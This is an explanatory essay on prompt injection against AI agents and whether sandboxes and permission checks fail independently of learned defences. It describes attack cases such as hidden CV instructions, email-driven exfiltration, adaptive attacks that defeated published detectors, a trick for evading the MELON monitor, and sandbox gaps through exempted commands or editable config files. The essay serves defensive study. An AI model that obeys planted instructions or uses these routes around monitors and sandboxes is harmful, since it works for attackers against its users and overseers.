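# Whether sandboxes and permission limits fail independently of the language model they contain

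## Prompt injection, learned defences and deterministic layers

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act, for example by searching the web, sending email, editing files or running commands on a computer. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant text that makes the agent work for them instead of for its user. This attack is called prompt injection. Developers defend against it by training models to recognise and resist hostile text, and by surrounding the model with ordinary software, such as sandboxes and permission checks, that limits what the agent can do regardless of what it has read. The value of combining these defences depends on whether they fail for the same reasons.

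### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, which developers call the harness, to turn some of that text into actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model calling tools repeatedly in a loop.

In one turn of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and, often, notes from earlier sessions. The model reads the prompt and writes a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a mailbox search for "budget meeting". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the prompt as more text. The model then reads the updated prompt and writes either another call or its answer to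 the user. If the user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file, the agent needs a search, some retrievals and a write to disk, each on its own turn.

The model only writes a request, which other software carries out on the mailbox, so a program between the two can inspect the request and refuse it. The data that comes back to the model creates the problem, because search results, web pages and the bodies of emails all enter the prompt as text, alongside the instructions. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) point out in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that every further turn gives malicious data another opportunity to redirect the plan.

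### Why planted text can take over

David C contrasts prompt injection with an older weakness, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

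A language model has no place for such a partition. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next, so the developer's instructions and a stranger's email are both just earlier tokens. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may well do so. Training can make this less likely, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever rule it out. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on his behalf.

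Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace the old problem of confusing code with data to the basic design of digital computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. The problem is harder for agents because their job includes following instructions they find along the way. For example, an agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that is summarising a bug report, finds that the bug depends on another, and sensibly decides to summarise both. This differs from an attack in where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but agents are currently poorly equipped to tell where an instruction came from. Banning agents from acting on anything in retrieved text would stop the attack, but it would also prevent much of their useful work.

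An agent that follows planted instructions has been hijacked. Someone can write those instructions without ever having had access to the system.

### An email assistant and its attacker

An assistant that works in a user's mailbox might read her mail and files, search the web, send mail in her name, and display replies that can contain links and images. An attacker without her password can send her an email, or publish a web page that the assistant is likely to find, and wait for her to ask for a summary of the morning's messages.

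An attacker might want a private file. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar case, in which hidden instructions in an email from an unknown sender tell the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. Forwarding is the most obvious route, but Díaz and colleagues note that a hijacked agent can also put the data into a web address that it then visits, or into the address of an image in its reply, which the user's software fetches to display the image. Moving private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

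Or he might want to send a message from her account, such as one asking a colleague in finance to pay a new supplier. The harm comes from the colleague's trust in her, and no secret leaves the company.

The attacker might instead only want the user to believe something false, such as that a contract has no penalty clause or that her manager has already approved an invoice. The doctored CV is an example. The assistant doesn't need to call any tool beyond those it used to read the mail, because the attack consists entirely of a false sentence in its summary.

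A defence has to block different things for each of these goals. To steal the file, the attacker needs access to private data and a way to send it out. To forge the email, he needs the assistant's permission to send, and to falsify the summary, he needs only someone to read it. As a rule of thumb, David C takes the potential damage to be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This describes the theft and the forgery well but leaves out the false summary.

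### Judging text and judging actions

A learned defence relies on a trained model's output to protect an agent. Some developers train the agent's own model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks anything in a retrieved document. Developers can also add a classifier, a (usually smaller) model that flags likely attacks in the agent's inputs or outputs, or use a second language model as a judge. They also mark outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions, though this works only to the extent that the model takes the marking into account. All of these defences depend on how a model interprets text that the attacker partly wrote.

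Christodorescu and colleagues explain why security engineers dislike relying on a learned defence. Processors have a hardware flag that marks regions of memory as data, never to be run as a program, and many other protections depend on that flag working every time. A model that correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time is like a flag that works 99% of the time. Accidents might rarely trigger the remaining 1% of cases, but an attacker can use search and optimisation techniques to find inputs that seem harmless and get through.

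A deterministic layer is a protection in ordinary software that gives the same verdict on the same request and does not interpret the attacker's text. It checks the action the agent requests. For example, when the agent makes a call to send mail, a program can compare the recipient's address with a list of permitted addresses and refuse to send if there is no match. The comparison does not use the email that led the agent to make the request, so the result is the same however cleverly that email was written.

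Deterministic layers take several forms. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, write or run. An egress rule limits which network destinations a program may contact. An allowlist lists what is permitted, such as certain tools or recipients, and the software refuses everything else. All of these follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task requires. The written rules that a layer enforces are called its policy.

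To qualify, a defence must check what the agent is about to do rather than what the attacker wrote, so being ordinary software is not enough. A filter that blocks any email containing "ignore previous instructions" has no model in it and always gives the same answer for the same email, but its result still depends on the attacker's wording. David C warns against relying on filters of this sort because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

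Rules that check actions also have a weakness, because they take little account of context. Díaz and colleagues object that restrictions in classical software lack the awareness of context that a versatile agent needs, and can reduce its usefulness too much. For example, if the list of recipients holds only the user's colleagues, the assistant cannot mail her file to the attacker, but it also cannot answer a new customer. It can still send the forged request to accounts, which is on the list, and the list does nothing to prevent the false summary.

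### The claim for deterministic layers

Engineers layer protections so that one can catch what another misses. This is less likely to work when both are learned, because a single well-made email may mislead both the agent and the classifier that monitors it. Because of such common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats both protections, a second learned defence may add much less protection than its own test results suggest. The probability that both fail depends on how strongly their failures are correlated.

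Deterministic layers seem to offer a solution. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, makes the most confident case for them in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post summarising its reply to a January 2026 request for information from the US standards institute NIST. AWS recommends a "security box" around the agent, made of fixed controls outside the model's reasoning that every interaction with the world must pass through. "Model manipulation cannot bypass these controls," it says. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea in AgentSandbox, where a learned component decides how much of the user's data each task needs, and a fixed, rule-based firewall enforces hard limits on what goes in and out. They intend the firewall to hold when the learned component errs.

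The general argument for adding a deterministic layer is that it cannot be persuaded, so it breaks the tendency of learned defences to fail together. The premise is close to true by definition, but the conclusion also requires the layer to forbid the action the attacker wants and to check it at the moment it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, describes two scenarios in which a permission check gives no protection even though nobody has persuaded it. In the first, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch on every machine and to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and its permissions allow the deletion. In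 the second, the system checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result after an attacker has taken over one of the components.

Advice to use such layers is now close to universal. The six agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, recommends, among much else, least privilege, allowlists of approved tools, isolation and constraints that agents cannot override. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on attack detection alone, and sees continuing value in limits on tools and actions that no manipulation of the model's context can override. In September 2026 Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, went further in a chapter they wrote with three AWS specialists. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes the chapter's line "The model is never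 the control." They want a policy engine to evaluate every tool call and refuse any that no rule permits. They call this use of default-deny the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. Help Net Security's reporter concludes that it keeps working when the other defences fail.

MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture told a government technology event in October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. On 28 September, the chip maker Nvidia announced an open-source platform that combines monitoring with restricted workspaces and access controls, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*.

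Agreement on this scale shows what experienced people expect to work, but it does not measure how often a rule and a model fail together, and AWS sells the kind of policy engine it recommends. The advisers also disagree about how much rules can achieve. Díaz and colleagues hold that neither rules nor the model's judgement is enough alone, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that deterministic controls alone can balance security against usefulness, so both would keep learned defences alongside the rules.

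Some of the advice would even replace a rule with a model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. AWS expects that specialised agents might in time replace some of the fixed constraints that contain an agent, because they could respond to circumstances the rule writers did not foresee. Such an agent would again be reading and interpreting text, so an attacker who could get text in front of it could try to persuade it.

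## What independent failure means for a rule and for a model

Two protections fail independently when the failure of one gives no information about the failure of the other. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of all attacks. If it also misses 5% of the attacks that fool the agent, the classifier and the agent fail independently, and multiplying their miss rates gives the share of attacks that get past both.

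Multiplying the two failure rates gives the wrong answer when one cause can defeat both protections. Reliability engineers measure such common-cause failures with the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes it as the probability that a common cause takes out the other protections too. If two protections each fail 5% of the time and the beta factor is 10%, the common cause alone makes both fail 0.5% of the time, twice the 0.25% you would get by multiplying.

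### Two learned defences

With learned defences it is often hard to point to a single cause, so researchers measure how strongly the misses are correlated. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both defences miss exactly the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two defences that face the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

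p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product that independence predicts, and the second is what the correlation adds. When both defences have the same miss rate p, the formula simplifies to p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two defences each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400, get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% get past both, roughly ten times as many. The second defence still stops nearly half of the attacks the first one misses, but anyone who had tested it alone would have expected it to stop 95% of them.

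Building two things separately does not make them fail independently. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with a well-tested reference version.

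Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs.

In one subtle shared mistake, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people may make mistakes on the same parts of a problem because those parts are harder. They cautioned that they had studied only one small application, and that voting could still help, though perhaps less than people would expect from multiplying the failure rates.

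### Learned defences against an attacker who adapts

Random inputs are an easier test than an attacker, who can keep changing his text until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user himself tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or fairly weak automatic ones.

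The automatic attacks that Nasr and colleagues used all work in a loop. A program proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better texts. One version trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write the attacks. Another searches by keeping the most promising texts and using a language model to vary them. A third uses the target model's internal calculations to work out which words to change. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to write attacks by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

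| Kind of defence | Example | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% success |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
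| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test of the model | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Some successful attacks look harmless. One that got past a detector read like an office memo, saying that company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file.

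An attacker can adapt to a more elaborate design such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text rather than the user. The search found texts with an instruction to ignore the planted instructions if the model was only summarising, so the suspicious calls appeared only in the first run.

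On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, another 2025 paper, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, reached a similar result for eight defences of agents. Adaptive attacks beat each one more than half the time.

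Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, with plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. They also studied most defences in isolation, so their results do not give a value for ρ. The detector results are still directly relevant to stacking, because a successful text had to both get past the detector and hijack the model behind it. Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails.

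I would expect correlation to matter less than the miss rates here.

An attacker who adapts raises each defence's miss rate. If two defences each miss 90% of his attempts, 81% get past both even when the failures are independent. Even if only one text in 400 gets past both, an attacker who can try thousands will probably find one, and he can then reuse it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured correlations between the failures of seven safeguards against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Using 100 harmful requests, they attacked each safeguard separately with a search that adapted to it and recorded which requests got through. One safeguard, a separate guard model, blocked nearly everything. Pairwise correlations among the other six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

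These figures suggest a shared weakness, but two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get past any defence, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation. Knight and Leveson had suspected something similar of their programmers. If attack difficulty causes much of the correlation, choosing defences that look different may not remove it.

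The guard model cut the attacker's success from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. A deterministic statistical check for odd-looking text, which involves no model, blocked none of the attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards together, more attacks got through than separate measurements of each safeguard predicted, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

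### Permitted goals and blocked goals

A fixed rule on actions either permits or blocks each of the attacker's goals, however he words his text, so it doesn't have a miss rate in the same sense as a model. For example, the email assistant's list of colleagues blocks the theft of the file but permits the forged request to accounts.

Let h be the chance that an attempt hijacks the agent, and q the chance that a hijacked agent reaches a blocked goal through a flaw in the enforcement. The attacker then succeeds with probability h if his goal is permitted, and h × q if it is blocked. If h is 5% and q is 1%, he has a 5% chance of getting the forged request sent and a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000, of stealing the file.

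The difference grows if the attacker can try again. Over 50 independent attempts, his chance of at least one hijack, and therefore of reaching a permitted goal, rises to about 92%. His chance of reaching a blocked goal stays at zero if the enforcement has no flaw.

If the software may have a flaw, the result depends on what the 1% means. If it is a fresh 1% chance after each hijack, 50 attempts give the attacker about a 2.5% chance of success. Often it is better to treat it as a 1% chance that the software contains a usable flaw at all. His overall chance is then just over 0.9%, because in 99 cases out of 100 no number of attempts will help him. In the remaining case, the flaw works every time, on every system that runs the same software, until someone fixes it.

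Real attempts are not quite independent. Fifty versions of the same trick may all fail for the same reason, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 50 attempts.

An average over many attacks can also be misleading, because multiplying the two failure rates is right only for goals the rule blocks. Suppose a test uses ten equally common goals, of which the rule blocks nine. With the same values of h and q, about 0.55% of attacks succeed, so the rule seems to cut the danger roughly ninefold. But an attacker who knows the rule will choose the tenth goal and succeed 5% of the time, as if there were no rule.

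### Rules and models on the same actions

Yang tested whether rules and models miss the same things, using 1,119 descriptions of agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of these and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If they failed independently, 1.4% would have got past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges each missed 10.5%, so 1.1% would have got past both if they failed independently, but 5.2% did. Yang later added a judge from another vendor, and it was about as strongly correlated with the existing judges as they were with each other.

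This is the most direct evidence that a rule adds something a second model doesn't, but it is limited. Yang, the sole author, also built the rule set, and no attacker adapted their text to the gates. Yang reports that independence "was not established", because the uncertainty was too large to rule out a moderate link. Every gate missed most cases in another team's collection of risky code, and the pairs of a rule set and a judge were about halfway between independence and complete dependence there.

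The rules also did badly outside the areas they were written for, missing 53% of 87 dangerous actions that mostly involved cloud services and similar systems. Yang then added cloud rules, which lowered the rule set's overall miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A rule set can therefore improve on its own test without making the whole system safer.

### Four ways to tie the failures together

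Multiplying h by q assumes that hijacking the agent does not make the enforcement more likely to fail. Strictly, q must be the chance of failure given that the agent is already working for the attacker. Four design features can raise that chance or turn a blocked goal into a permitted one. They follow from how the layers work, not from experiments.

One way a layer can lose its independence from the model is by reading the attacker's text. Yang's rules come close to this because they look for patterns in the wording of an action, and a hijacked agent may be able to write the same command differently. Yang acknowledges that someone who knows the rules could phrase a dangerous action to get past all of them. The attacker can then search for text that gets past both the rules and the model, much as with two learned defences.

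The list of recipients doesn't have this weakness, because the attacker can't disguise an address without changing where the message goes. A layer avoids the weakness when it checks something that determines the action's effect, rather than only a description of the action. MELON compares two sets of tool calls. Ordinary software can make that comparison, but a model that has read the attacker's text produced both sets.

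The agent may also be able to change the layer's settings. If the list of permitted recipients is in a file that the assistant can edit, a hijacked assistant can add the attacker's address and then send him the private file. The rule correctly allows this because the address is now on the list. q is then close to 1, so the chance of theft rises from 0.05% back to about 5%. Christodorescu and colleagues list a failure of tamper resistance as one cause of a real attack that ran commands through the coding agent Amp.

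Third, a model may have written the policy. A planted document might lead it to add a recipient or grant an extra permission, and the software would then reliably enforce that mistake. The danger is smaller if the model sees only the user's request when it writes the policy, though it may still misjudge what the task needs.

Finally, an agent that can write and run programs can find and attack flaws in the software that enforces its limits, so q depends on the agent's abilities and how long it has. A more capable model might resist planted instructions better, which lowers h, but be more dangerous once hijacked because it is better at finding flaws. Testing the sandbox with a weaker agent would then underestimate q.

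### The reference monitor

In computer security, a reference monitor is software that decides whether to allow each request. The idea goes back to a 1972 report by James Anderson. A reference monitor must meet three conditions: every request goes through it, nothing it controls can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify that it works.

The first condition rules out a permission check that runs only at start-up, like the one in a scenario in the six agencies' guidance. Zhang and colleagues call the same requirement complete mediation, trace it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and stress that the check must happen at every attempt, not only the first.

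Choosing where to check an agent's actions can be difficult. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is almost meaningless, because the same click can open a menu or pay a bill. A system called ceLLMate instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, since these show what the click would do.

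Protecting the monitor against tampering means keeping the policy, and the software that enforces it, out of the agent's reach. The monitor must also be small enough for people to verify, which helps defend the enforcing software against attack because flaws are easier to find in a small program. This requirement rules out using a language model as the monitor because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

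Meeting all three conditions keeps q low, but it doesn't make the policy a good one. If the policy lets the assistant write to the accounts department, even a perfect monitor will let the forged request through. The conditions also don't prevent a model from writing the policy, or the policy from relying on wording that the attacker can change.

The remaining protection comes from permitting less. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user of GitLab, a site where programmers manage their work, who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the policy permits only that, a hijacked agent couldn't change the code or read other projects, but it could still post a false comment in the user's name.

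## Sandboxes that limit files and processes

Coding agents are especially hard to restrict because their job includes running programs that nobody has seen before. A coding agent edits a software project's files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Developers can give an email assistant a list of permitted recipients, but they can't list in advance every program a coding agent will need. They instead let the agent run almost any command and limit what the programs can access.

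### From the command to the kernel

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and a comment planted in the project leads the model to write a command that would change a file elsewhere in her home folder. The harness starts a new process to run the command and passes the operating system the restrictions for that process.

The process can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file, start another program or contact another computer, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The request specifies an operation and a file, and doesn't include the planted comment. The kernel checks the request against the restrictions on the process. Because the file is outside the project, the kernel returns an error and the file stays unchanged.

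The same restrictions apply to any program that the command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the chip maker's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), gives this as the reason for enforcing limits in the operating system. The harness can inspect a command before it runs, but it can't monitor or control the command's subprocesses. For example, an allowlist might include the command that runs a project's tests. The agent may have written those tests, so permission to run them is in effect permission to run anything. A model acting as a judge has the same difficulty. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by the same team, notes that judges tend to accept such commands because ordinary software work depends on them.

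Anthropic draws a similar distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Permission rules check the text of a command before it runs, while the operating system limits the running process, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

On a Mac, sandboxes usually rely on Seatbelt, which runs a program under a written profile of permitted and forbidden operations. Linux provides separate mechanisms that developers have to combine. Namespaces give a process its own view of the computer's folders, processes and network connections, and a tool called bubblewrap sets them up. Seccomp blocks chosen kinds of system call, and Landlock restricts access to files. The AI code editor Cursor uses seccomp and Landlock together, partly because a seccomp filter can't easily identify which file a program is requesting.

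The order in which a sandbox applies its rules also matters. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), the Linux sandbox for OpenAI's coding agent Codex first makes the whole disk read-only, then makes the project folder writable. Programs can therefore read a folder that the developers forgot about, but they can't change it.

### What a sandbox shares with the host

The host is the computer that runs the sandbox. Process-level sandboxes such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap run the agent's programs on the host's kernel, usually among the user's files. If the rules fail to block a file, the agent can read it, and a flaw in the kernel may let a program bypass the rules entirely.

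A container gives a group of programs their own set of files, plus any folders that somebody has shared from the host, so a private file that nobody thought about is usually absent. But containers share the host's kernel, and *What is Sandbox Security?*, by the container software company Docker, warns that a kernel vulnerability bypasses all of their controls. Red Hat (2026), which sells Linux to businesses, describes a flaw disclosed this year that lets an unprivileged program corrupt the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory for every program to use. The attack works every time, and CISA lists the flaw among those that attackers are known to exploit.

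A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the virtual machine, but to reach the host it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor include that it checks every access and that it is small enough to verify. A modern kernel meets the first of these fairly well, since programs can't open a file without going through it. It does badly on the second, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than anyone can verify. A virtual machine helps by adding a smaller, simpler boundary behind the kernel.

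Agents on a programmer's own computer mostly rely on process-level restriction. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explains why Cursor chose it for the Mac. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run, so a program written by a hijacked agent could have inherited the trust the Mac gives Cursor. These drawbacks presumably matter less when the agent runs on its maker's computers. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in virtual machines, and OpenAI runs its cloud version of Codex in containers.

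Even a perfect virtual machine doesn't protect the data inside it. In a comparison of these options, Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and any sandbox with a writable project folder lets the agent alter the code. Red Hat similarly says that no single sandbox technology handles both leaked secrets and kernel flaws, and proposes a virtual machine with a second layer inside it that controls what the agent may contact.

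### How three coding agents use their sandboxes

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use much the same operating-system features, but their settings differ. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's computer starts with its sandbox on. The programs it runs can write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Claude Code starts with its sandbox off. When the user turns it on, the programs Claude Code runs can write to the working folder and a temporary folder. They can also read nearly everything on the computer, including files containing passwords and access keys, unless the user blocks those files.

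Cursor runs sandboxed commands without approval and asks the user when a command needs access outside the sandbox, most often to the internet. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure measures convenience rather than security, though convenience may be why many people turn a sandbox on. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

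A sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools that read and edit files follow permission rules instead, so blocking a private file in the sandbox settings does not block the file-reading tool from opening it. Extra tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events) run with the user's full access. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended work. To put everything behind one boundary, it advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic supplies.

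A sandbox can also be off when the user thinks it is on. If a component that the sandbox needs isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox, although an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. Some ordinary tools don't work inside the sandbox, so users can exempt them. An exempted command runs with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if the exemption covers a script in the project, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

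Codex has a similar problem inside containers, which may block the features its own sandbox needs. OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and turning off the inner sandbox, but warns that a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes, which rules out running it without a sandbox.

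None of these gaps requires a flaw in the Linux kernel. They all count towards q, the probability in the earlier formula that enforcement fails once a hijack has succeeded. For an ordinary user, a missing component or a careless exemption may well contribute more to q than a kernel flaw.

### Files that other programs run later

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory: limiting network connections, blocking writes to files outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

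A sandbox limits what programs do while they run inside it, but other programs may later use the files they leave behind. For example, a terminal runs the commands in a start-up file each time the user opens a new window. A hijacked agent that could edit this file wouldn't need to attack the kernel, because its commands would run with the user's access the next time she opened a terminal. Other files set where common tools send data, and some folders hold programs that the computer runs by name. NVIDIA wants organisations to block writes to known sensitive locations even if the user approves the write.

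Configuration files inside the project are harder to protect, because they sit among files that the agent is supposed to edit. They can define hooks, start extra tool servers, list the commands that need no approval, or hold instructions that an agent reads at the start of each session. A hijacked agent that edits them might run code outside the sandbox or give itself wider permissions, much as the email assistant could add the attacker to its list of recipients. If it adds instructions, later sessions may start out hijacked. If the project is shared, the change can also reach everyone who downloads a copy. Under NVIDIA's rules, the agent may not edit these files even with the user's approval, so only the user may change them, by hand.

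The makers follow this advice to different degrees. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings, hooks and skills (packaged instructions and scripts), along with several start-up and editor files, and the user can't exempt any of these paths. Codex makes its settings folder read-only where one exists, as well as the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history and hooks. The code editor Zed doesn't let its agent ask for write access to the Git folder, because hooks there run outside the sandbox.

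Cursor's Mac profile, as Haugland published it, blocks most of the editor's settings folder but not the subfolders for rules, commands and skills. The exemption is convenient for users who want the agent to write its own rules, but NVIDIA says these kinds of files can give an attacker lasting influence over an agent.

Protection also depends on when the sandbox checks these paths. On a Mac, Anthropic's separate sandbox program checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it lists the protected files once, at launch, and doesn't cover files the session creates later. The permission check in the six agencies' scenario has the same weakness because it runs only at start-up, but the Linux sandbox leaves only some files unprotected.

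In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner of the security company Pillar Security says his team presented at the Black Hat conference seven escapes from the sandboxes of popular coding tools. In each, trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with the restricted agent in a way that broke the intended boundary. He concludes that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output.

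Taken literally, this includes the programmer. She will probably run the agent's code on her own computer, outside the sandbox, and later on her company's servers. A coding agent has to be able to write code, so a malicious change to the project is a permitted goal, and the attacker's chance of achieving it is h. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance leaves it to the user to check for manipulated output.

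### What "sandboxed" can mean

The blogger georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a scale for comparing products. It grades each protection from 0 to 4 by how hard it is to get around. Applied to a private key in a user's home folder, the grades might look like this:

| Strength | Definition | The private key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Any program can read it |
| 1, cooperative | Programs can ignore the limit | A setting asks programs not to read it |
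| 2, software-enforced | Other software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it | The harness refuses to let its file tool read it |
| 3, kernel-enforced | The process cannot undo the limit | The kernel refuses to open the file |
| 4, structural | The resource is absent | Nobody has put the key in the virtual machine |

The scheme grades each product separately on seven layers, including host isolation, files, network and credentials. The hosted service E2B gets 4, the highest possible grade, for isolation because each agent has its own small virtual machine, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can freely read any secrets it receives. Claude Code gets 3 for isolation, files and network, and 1 for credentials. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an October 2026 opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that the scheme counts data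 theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Although both products are "sandboxed", neither meets this test because each scores 1 for credentials.

Codex's cloud version shows how to reach a 4 for credentials. OpenAI makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent has none of these secrets to steal, however good it is at finding flaws.

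The taxonomy behind these grades is a first version awaiting community review, and according to TechRadar, its compilers inferred nearly every grade from documentation instead of testing the product. A single grade can also hide gaps in coverage. For example, Claude Code's 3 for files applies to its shell sandbox, which is off by default and doesn't restrict the built-in file tools.

I am also wary of the rule for combining products, which gives the combination the higher of the two grades at each layer. That is sound only if the stronger protection covers everything the weaker one does and joining the two creates no new way around either.

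### One path around three checks

In October 2026, news sites described a flaw in the desktop version of Claude Code that shows how deterministic protections can fail together. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that three layers protected the pane that displays web pages from the user's project. One stopped scripts from running in the page, another limited what the page could access, and a third filtered its requests for files and other resources.

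Researchers at the security company Noma Labs found that some pages took a different route through the program before they appeared in the pane, and that the protections didn't work as intended on that route. A script in a malicious page could read private files, including access keys, and send them to an attacker without asking the user's permission. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. After Anthropic closed the first route to the files, the researchers found another, and the company then issued a broader fix. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the correction to August and attributes the flaw to several interacting design defects, because the alternative route changed which protections applied.

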